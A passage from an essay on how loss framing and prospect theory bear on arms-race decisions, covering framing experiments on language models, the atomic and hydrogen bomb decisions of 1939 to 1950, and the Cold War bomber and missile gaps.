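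In Payne's study, the military confrontations produced larger framing effects than the merger or the trade dispute, but the sports match produced by far the largest effect, and the career decision produced a sizeable one in the wrong direction. These results only partly support Payne's claim in the abstract that framing effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. In the three English-language geopolitical scenarios, the models chose the most aggressive option only once.

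Payne also gave two of the models purely mathematical versions of the choice. They almost always answered that they were indifferent, and when they had to choose, they took the certain option every time. Framing the choice as a gain or a loss made no difference. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios.

But that language changed the facts as well as the frame. In the championship match, the team is level in the gain version but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version, where a guaranteed half-point is useless. In the border dispute, the occupied land rightfully belongs to the leader's country in the loss version, while in the gain version the rival's aggression is an excuse to take more control. Someone who isn't loss-averse might still fight harder for their own territory than for somebody else's.

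The experiment is only indirect evidence about people. Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce how people write about crises, which may differ from how officials behave in them. Asking one model the same question 25 times also isn't like asking 25 officials. The results are more directly relevant to officials who ask a model for advice. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and that instructing models to decide rationally reduced their biases. Models newer than Payne's might therefore be just as susceptible to framing, but tests of models from 2025 can't establish this.

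### The missing reference point

Historians who apply prospect theory to a leader's decision have to work out what the leader thought they had to lose, whereas experimenters can tell their subjects. The theory gives historians little help with this, a problem raised by both Jack Levy and Robert Jervis, political scientists who examined its use in international relations. A historian can explain a gamble by picking a reference point that puts the leader in a losing position, and can explain caution by picking a different one. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) make much the same complaint in economics, that an unspecified reference point leaves too much freedom for a rigorous test.

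Baillon and colleagues also ran an experiment, with payoffs of up to a week's salary, to find out which reference points people use. Most participants used either the status quo or a security level, the best result they could guarantee themselves. Between 10% and 20% used their expectations.

That narrows the choice, but not by enough. Take the earlier example of the country that must either sign away half of its 100-point lead or risk all of it on an even chance. The status quo is 100. The security level is 50, because the agreement guarantees that much. With the 1992 formulas, the predictions are:

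| Reference point | Agreement | Crash programme | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo (100) | −70.4 | −58.8 | Crash programme |
| Security level (50) | 0 | 13.2 − 32.0 = −18.8 | Agreement |

So the two commonest reference points in the experiment predict opposite decisions. A historian free to choose between them could explain either decision.

Researchers need evidence of the reference point that doesn't depend on the decision. The best source is private papers written before the options were under discussion. A budget forecast, a diary or an intelligence estimate may show whether officials were comparing their position with last year's, with the rival's, or with a plan they had failed to meet. Speeches are weaker evidence, since a politician may talk about losing ground in order to win votes for a programme already chosen for other reasons.

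Disagreements inside a government can also help show whether framing influenced a decision. *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict* (Winger, 2017) argues that civilian and military authorities can see the same crisis from different reference points because they have different responsibilities. It examines the 1976 Korean axe murder incident, in which North Korean soldiers killed two American officers during a dispute over trimming a tree. If officials share the same intelligence, and those who feel they have lost more ground consistently prefer the riskier option, framing becomes a better explanation for their disagreement. The evidence is stronger still if an official changes sides after hearing the same options described differently, while their estimates of the rival and the dangers stay the same.

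To show that a loss frame influenced a decision, a historian has to document the frame and also show that the officials chose the option they themselves considered riskier, and that their own estimates didn't already favour it. Starting a weapons programme may look reckless in hindsight, but officials convinced that a rival was about to strike may have thought it riskier not to start one.

### Committees, advisers and repeated decisions

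Government decisions seldom rest on one person's answer to one question, and voting can magnify a bias that members of a group share. Suppose nine ministers vote independently on the disease problem, each with the same chance of choosing the gamble as the politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' experiment. A majority will choose the gamble 98% of the time if they all read about deaths, but 29% of the time if they all read about lives saved. That difference is 69 percentage points, compared with 39 for individual politicians.

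That calculation assumes that everyone hears the same description. An adviser who controls the briefing can make that happen, but if ministries have different reference points, the framing effects may partly cancel out. Discussion may bring out what the first description omitted, or it may push the group further towards the view most members already held, which psychologists call group polarisation.

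Officials also mostly risk other people's lives and money. *Who's been framed?* reports smaller framing effects when people made financial gambles for somebody else, perhaps because they cared less about the outcome emotionally, but other experiments have found no consistent difference. Officials whose careers depend on the outcome are also deciding partly for themselves.

A government that faces a decision repeatedly can learn from it, but can also chase its losses. Sheffer and colleagues described a $500 million loan programme that had failed to recover its costs, and asked politicians and citizens whether to put in another $100 million. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. This isn't clear evidence of chasing losses, because the department running the programme forecast that the extra money would recover everything. The size of the earlier loss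 also made no clear difference, with 86% of politicians voting to continue when the shortfall was $50 million and 81% when it was $200 million. Politicians may have been more willing than citizens to believe the department. Telling some politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted an answer didn't clearly change their votes.

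## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1950

In 1939 a few physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in 1949 some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. Both times the United States responded by building the weapon. Germany had given up on a bomb before the Americans broke ground on their first bomb factory, but the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when President Harry Truman ordered one.

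### Szilard's fear of a German bomb

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, the year he fled Germany. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split the uranium atom, and a chain reaction now looked possible.

Szilard's first proposal, early in 1939, was that other physicists keep their measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs, and that spring German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. Szilard then tried to stop Germany from getting uranium. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), he and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, approached Albert Einstein because Germany might get ore from the Belgian Congo and Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium. That plan led to Einstein's letter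 to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which warned that research on chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs.

Einstein (1939) gave Roosevelt two pieces of evidence about Germany. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry, worked at that institute. This was thin evidence for a bomb programme, but it was a good guess, as the army's weapons office took over German uranium research that September.

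Roosevelt responded modestly to the letter, which his adviser Alexander Sachs delivered on 11 October 1939. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the first government funds at $6,000. The full industrial effort, later known as the Manhattan Project, began on 6 December 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then officials had known about the German danger for two years, a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the United States had come much closer to war. The fear of losing to Germany does not seem to have been enough on its own to make Roosevelt gamble in 1939.

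German officials reached the opposite conclusion from similar physics. Early in 1942 the army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. In June Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer came away not expecting a bomb in time, but he kept paying for work on a small reactor.

The Allies had little intelligence about German physics. They did not set up a mission to look for the German bomb programme, code-naming the mission Alsos, until late 1943, when construction of the American plants was well advanced. By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof.

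Claim 1 was therefore reasonable in 1939 and false by mid-1942. The Germans didn't know how far the American project had got, so Germany would have ended the war without a bomb even if the Allies had not tried to build one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail. But nobody could have known that in 1939. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, has used Szilard's mistake as a warning to people who believe they are in an AI race.

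### After the rival had gone

In November 1944, the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Weizsäcker, whose family Einstein had mentioned in his 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from the papers that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Groves waited for confirmation, which came the following spring when Alsos captured the unfinished German reactor.

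In the basic calculation, *r* had fallen almost to zero, and the original argument no longer gave any reason to go on.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, worked on the bomb only as long as he thought Germany might build one. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes two doubts he had before he left. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then fighting most of the German army. He also noticed how long the work was taking, and reasoned that if a bomb was this hard for the Americans, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. In an interview that *Joseph Rotblat* reproduces, he explained that he had stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project,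 he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of the others too, and Rotblat asked himself why they had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He counted all of these scientists as a minority with a social conscience, and thought that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

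His departure had little chance of changing his colleagues' minds. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Rotblat's superior a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. The accusations were easy to refute, but Rotblat could leave only if he kept his reasons to himself, so he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues never heard that he objected on principle, so his refusal could not influence them in the way Glover hoped such refusals would.

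The project continued and acquired new purposes. In 1939 the purpose had been to avoid being the only side without a bomb. By the summer of 1945 it was to defeat Japan, which had no bomb and no prospect of building one, and Groves had seen the project as directed at the Soviet Union for over a year. Neither of these later purposes depended on the argument that a rival would build the bomb. Someone could support the bomb because they believed it would shorten the war with Japan, without fearing a rival bomb. But few people would have spent so much to get a bomb for that purpose alone, and by late 1944 most of the money had been spent. The two bombs dropped in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people in Japan, a country that had played no part in the original reasoning.

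The project was meant to forestall one rival, but it also created another in the Soviet Union. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the Soviets' highest priority by the late 1940s was an atomic bomb "to counter the American nuclear power".

### The end of the American monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that it would need four or five years. Herbert York (1975), who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most officials and members of Congress were astonished anyway. Many had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. They had also come to see the American monopoly as compensation for the larger armies of the Communist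 countries, so when it ended they felt that something had to replace it.

Teller and several allies in Congress and the Pentagon proposed the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and designers can make the explosion larger by adding fuel. Truman apparently first heard of the idea in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

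The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) called for more bomb material, atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosting" atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel. It also gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years. But none of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme to build it.

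Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that recommended never building the weapon and warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, but did not rely on this. Even if the Russians succeeded, they argued, an American programme would not have deterred them from trying, and the United States could answer an attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

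This argument disputes claim 3. In the basic calculation, the majority was arguing that *q* was no lower than *r*, because the Soviet programme would go ahead at the same pace whether or not the United States built a Super. An American Super could then be worth having only if it deterred the Soviet Union from using its own, and the majority thought that atomic bombs already did this.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, signed a separate minority annex. They used stronger moral language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted Truman to declare the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and would still have its atomic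 bombs.

### Truman's decision

In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the five commissioners told Truman in November that they disagreed about building the Super. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others opposed it, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to raise international control with Moscow in secret and to build the weapon if that failed. All five accepted the same technical premises. They thought the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States would probably detect the first Russian test. They also thought that building Supers might not greatly increase the area American bombs could destroy by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs.

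Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly" and shake the confidence of Western Europe. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that Truman could more easily reverse a decision not to build than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) did not share these doubts. On 23 November they wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". The second statement is claim 1 almost word for word. The General Advisory Committee's majority would have agreed with it, but drew a different conclusion from it. The Chiefs wrote that the military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. They also thought that an American Super might deter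 war, but did not estimate how much it would add to the deterrent effect of the bombs the United States already had.

Truman asked the secretary of state Dean Acheson, the defence secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal for a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. They met him on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing. In a widely repeated account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that there was therefore no choice. Oxford University Press gives a blunter version, in which Truman had already made up his mind and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?"

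Truman's formal order was milder than either remark. In his letter to Lilienthal, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a pace to be agreed with the Defense Department. He told the public only that work would continue. The New York Review of Books notes that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. Between the two orders, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos during the war who had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, was arrested.

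Truman's question, "Can the Russians do it?", was about ability. A yes would not establish claim 1, which concerns what the Russians would do if the Americans abstained, or any of the other three claims. R. Gordon Arneson, who assisted Acheson, made the same jump in Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990). He said that there had been no real choice because "if we didn't do it, certainly the Russians would", and added the British, the French and perhaps Pakistan. Pakistan could not plausibly have built a hydrogen bomb in 1950, so Arneson was evidently mixing later events into his recollection.

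### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and had started work on one. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes a memo of September 1945 in which the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light nuclei. In June 1948 the government added a second group of theorists to the work, including the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov.

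The reason for adding it is awkward for the American argument. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, says that Fuchs's information about American research was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American programme and strengthened their own. No such programme existed. York writes that American work on the Super had never had a high priority and had produced nothing practical. In 1948, Soviet leaders were acting on their own version of claim 1, with too high an estimate of *r*. Their programme helped to make Truman's estimate correct in 1950.

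On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government formally ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the order was a response, since the Soviet work had been growing for years and York dates both countries' high-priority programmes to late 1949 and early 1950.

| Date | Country | Test | Approximate yield | Design |
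| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1951 | United States | George | 225 kilotons | Experiment to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true superbomb, with liquid fuel; too bulky to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, or "Layer Cake" | 400 kilotons | Part fission, part fusion; limited in size |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb with solid fuel; adaptable for aircraft |
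| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet superbomb |

(A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton that of a million tons.)

If Joe 4 counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was about nine months behind the United States. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) argues for comparing bombs of corresponding design instead, which makes the gap three years. The design matters because Joe 4 could not have been scaled up to many megatons, while the design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951, and that Mike used, had no obvious limit. Even so, Joe 4 could be dropped from an aircraft and was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, as Wellerstein and Geist note in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017).

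### York's calculation and Sakharov's objection

York worked out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice, in his 1975 article and his book *The Advisors* (1976). In both of his main scenarios, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests Joe 4 in August 1953, as it really did.

York reasons that by then the Americans would already have had a bomb to match it. In November 1952 they tested King, an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, which was probably more powerful than Joe 4. Joe 4 would therefore have let the Soviet Union match, but not exceed, the damage that one American bomb could do. The Americans would have detected the test, seen that it was partly thermonuclear, and started a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, they would have tested Mike in April 1956. York thinks they might have tested it as early as September 1955, because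 computers had improved and the work on boosting would have given them experimental results.

In the worst plausible case, the Soviet superbomb still arrives in November 1955, which puts the Americans between two months ahead and five months behind. A country typically needs several years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, so York judged that the larger American capacity to produce weapons would have mattered much more than those five months.

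York thought it more likely that the first Soviet superbomb would have been delayed until after the American one, and he guessed 1957 or 1958. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists wouldn't have known that a much better design existed, and they would have had no fallout from it to analyse. He also saw a chance, well below even, that the delay would have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev could agree to limit the weapon. York thought such an agreement valuable enough to justify some risk.

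The usual reply cites Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990). He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the bomb project, already understood the weapon's potential and could not have been dissuaded from pursuing it. In his view, they would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on and exploited it either way. Sakharov worked on the programme, but he was a young theorist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so his account is an informed judgement rather than a report of what Stalin said.

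Sakharov is most often quoted for his view that Stalin would have pressed on with the hydrogen bomb, but York already assumed this in his calculation. The two disagreed about whether Stalin could have gained anything by it. Sakharov thought the Soviet leaders would have exploited American folly at the first opportunity. York thought there would have been little to exploit, since the United States would still have had its atomic bombs and time to catch up. York's slim hope of an agreement depended on leaders who came to power after Stalin's death in March 1953, so Sakharov's remark about Stalin can't rule it out.

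York's more likely outcome is shakier than his worst case, because it depends on how much the Soviet scientists learned from Mike. According to a history of the tests in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), which supports York, American tests both prodded other countries and gave them essential information through the fallout. Soviet evidence is less clear. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. He had noticed the American test, but he seems to have taken Mike for a device of the same type and so missed its main lesson. Sakharov recalled that colleagues collected snow, hoping to find traces of Mike, and that a chemist poured the sample down the drain. As *Scientific American* notes, Sakharov openly claimed credit for the Layer Cake but was oddly vague about where the idea for the true superbomb came from. If that idea owed nothing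 to Mike, the delay to 1957 or 1958 disappears, and only York's worst case remains.

A weakness of York's worst case is that he counted megatons and production lines but not political effects. In his alternative world, the Soviet Union could have announced in August 1953 that it alone had a hydrogen bomb. Dean had worried about how this kind of news would affect Western Europe, and a stock of 500-kiloton atomic bombs might not have reassured people there after the announcement.

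### Whether the hydrogen bomb needs a loss frame

Advocates of the Super argued in terms of loss. By York's account, they said that forgoing it would at best mean choosing to become a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They measured this loss against the American atomic monopoly, which had just ended on the schedule that experts had predicted. An official who had believed that prediction would have expected something close to parity by 1950, and would not have counted the Soviet test as a loss.

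But Truman's decision makes sense without any such effect. His advisers correctly told him that the Soviet Union could build the weapon. The committee's majority thought a decade might not be enough for the Soviets to do it, but they needed only about six years. According to Galison and Bernstein (1989), one question in the debate was whether the United States could morally refuse to build the bomb, given what Americans believed about Stalin. Someone who shared those beliefs could honestly have estimated *L*, the loss from a Soviet monopoly, as very high.

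The split among the commissioners is more suggestive. They had agreed in writing about Soviet abilities and the modest military value of the Super, so poor information can't explain their three-to-two split. Lilienthal compared the Super with the atomic bombs the United States already had and saw little to gain, while Dean compared having it with being the only power without it and saw a great deal to lose. Different reference points would produce this disagreement, but so would different moral views or different opinions about whether bigger bombs deter anyone. None of the five is on record as changing his vote when somebody described the same options differently.

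A loss-frame explanation also requires that Truman chose what he considered the riskier option, and it is not clear that he did. The committee thought that building the weapon was the dangerous course. The Joint Chiefs thought it was riskier to go without the weapon and hope that Stalin did too, and they saw building it more as a precaution. Truman had domestic reasons to agree with them. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was pressing for a crash programme, and Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it. *History Today* adds that he seems to have had little real doubt.

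Truman's final meeting took only seven minutes, but it ended more than three months of debate, in which Acheson had talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal. The case that the decision was distorted is stronger for the options that Truman's government dropped. Acheson reportedly couldn't see how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. That is a good objection to the majority's plan, which relied on example, but a weaker one to the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because the United States expected to detect a violation and could have started building then. After years of fruitless talks at the United Nations about inspection, Arneson thought that any enforceable agreement was hopeless while Stalin was in charge, but Fermi and Rabi's pledge needed no inspectors. Even Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners who wanted the bomb, had proposed a secret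 approach to Moscow first, but Truman announced the programme without making one.

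## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Over the next decade, American officials also expected it to build hundreds of long-range bombers, and then hundreds of long-range missiles. Both weapons existed, unlike the German atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union built far fewer than the officials expected.

### The bomber gap

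In April 1954 American air attachés at a rehearsal for Moscow's May Day air show reported seeing at least 12, and perhaps 20, bombers of a new type. The Americans called it the Bison and thought it might be able to reach the United States. At another show, on 13 July 1955, the attachés counted 28 Bisons. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew.

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan explains how analysts turned these sightings into a forecast. They worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from captured German photographs. They then assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers were speeding up at a standard rate, and that the Soviets would open a second factory. From this they forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. They also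 thought the Soviet Union would need about 500 to attack the American targets it presumably had in mind, so the two guesses seemed to confirm each other.

The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) cites a higher forecast, made in 1955, of nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

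Economists at the CIA found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails, which ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The 28 planes at the 1955 show may have been the entire fleet. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it. Meanwhile, the United States had expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022).

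### Sputnik and the first missile forecast

The Air Force was still defending its bomber forecast on 26 August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States did not fly an ICBM successfully until November 1958.

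On 7 November 1957, the Security Resources Panel, a group of experts chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, presented *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually known as the Gaither report, to the National Security Council. The report grew out of a study of civil defence shelters, and more than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel's first concern was that a surprise missile attack might destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground by 1959 or 1960. That would leave the United States with little to retaliate with, and it relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

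In December the intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate for the government, forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Before Sputnik, they had expected the first few operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly close to the truth. He calls the later forecasts a somewhat panicked reaction. Kaplan thinks Air Force analysts took the figure of 500 from the bomber forecast and applied it to missiles. The CIA economists who had disproved the bomber forecast went along with this one because they had never doubted that the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at the United States.

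### Forecasts and actual launchers

Doubts about the forecast began in 1958, when Soviet ICBM testing slowed sharply. By that summer the Americans had detected only six tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that there must have been many more. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy 100 missiles must have carried out more than six. His logic was sound, but he trusted the forecast of 100 missiles over the count of six tests. Over the following months, Dulles's staff slowly accepted that the count was right, which meant the forecast was wrong.

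In August 1959 a panel of missile experts found that the Soviets had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the intelligence agencies adopted that view in their estimate of February 1960. Some senators suspected a trick after the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, explained that there was no missile gap because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build, not what they could build.

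By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they printed three forecasts and let each agency choose among them. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* reproduces their conclusions. The agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing ICBMs and had not positively identified any operational launch sites.

The table compares the declassified forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

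| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: agreed or CIA figure | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: agreed or CIA figure | Mid-1963: Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No dissent | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
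| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | **91** | |

The Army and Navy made more accurate estimates. In August 1960 they forecast that the Soviets would have 50 launchers by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. In June 1961 they thought the Soviets had only "a few".

Two new sources settled the matter. An American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by July 1961 later flights had revealed two ICBM complexes. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies then issued the estimate of 21 September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from which the Air Force again dissented. It judged that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too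 cumbersome, and to wait for a better design.

### Why the error lasted

People who doubted the missile gap had to prove that the Soviet missiles were not there. U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles, so anyone could suppose that the launch sites were somewhere else. SAC's intelligence officers suggested barn silos and medieval monasteries. At the height of the controversy, President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for arms control. The flights ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites. The first successful satellite flight brought back more usable film than all 24 U-2 flights together.

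In the meantime, analysts estimated what factories could produce. The low forecast of February 1960 assumed one missile plant, and the high forecast assumed two. But a missile also needs a launcher, fuel, communications and a trained crew. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

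The agencies also based their estimates on what they thought the Soviet Union wanted. In 1960 they calculated how many missiles it would need to cripple SAC's bases, then admitted the answer depended too much on their assumptions to be reliable. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed the Soviets sought decisive superiority, and forecast accordingly. His Army counterpart objected that the failure to find missiles was evidence too, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made different assumptions, and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately.

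The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. A year later the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. Khrushchev may have hoped to intimidate the Americans, but he also gave them a reason to build more missiles.

Many Americans had reasons to believe him. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the experts who judge a threat often work for organisations that would benefit from an alarming answer. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, run by the Air Force, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for the Army and Navy, whose forecasts were the lowest. Lanphier's company hoped to sell missiles. He took his complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, a former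 Air Force secretary who wanted to be president and was eager to publicise any sign of American weakness.

John F. Kennedy, another Democratic senator, made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, which he won. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as wanting to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", which he thought were mostly differences of degree. That let him use the alarm over the gap without defending any particular forecast. Belfield thinks it is still unclear how far Kennedy himself believed in the gap.

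Self-interest doesn't explain every forecast. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet its intelligence chief expected more Soviet launchers than the CIA did in both August 1960 and June 1961.

### Eisenhower's resistance

In 1958 Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and reported that they had relied on a second Bison factory that didn't exist and on mistaken guesses about production. On 29 August Symington brought Eisenhower a letter warning that his intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources couldn't know everything that senior officials knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and an American radar in Turkey, but he couldn't defend himself in public by citing them because both were secret.

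Eisenhower accepted some of the demands. Bird and Bird note that after Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and it deployed its first ICBMs in 1959. But he resisted the larger build-up his critics wanted. He also had an interest in doubting the gap, since he would have taken the blame for it.

### How much fear of loss explains

The word "gap" makes American superiority, or at least parity, the reference point. In an influential article in January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the Air Force-sponsored research organisation RAND, also presented the situation as a loss. He warned that the United States might soon be unable to retaliate after a surprise attack.

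But most of the people who wanted more missiles saw this as prudence, in Garthoff's account, and not as a gamble. They thought that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. In the basic calculation, this treats *d* × *D*, the expected harm from building, as almost zero, because it ignores the possibility that an American build-up would provoke a Soviet one, or a crisis. Prospect theory does predict that people who ignore a small chance of disaster will build to avoid a likely loss. Garthoff's simpler explanation is that American analysts hardly ever considered that Soviet plans might depend on American ones.

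The Army, the Air Force and Eisenhower heard the same warning of a possible loss but reacted differently, which suggests that the loss frame wasn't decisive. They had different interests, and Eisenhower had better information. RAND's analysts had worse information, because after 1958 they no longer received the national estimates and relied on the Air Force's figures. To test whether their conclusions held under optimistic assumptions, they imagined attacks by only 150 or 250 missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected 50.

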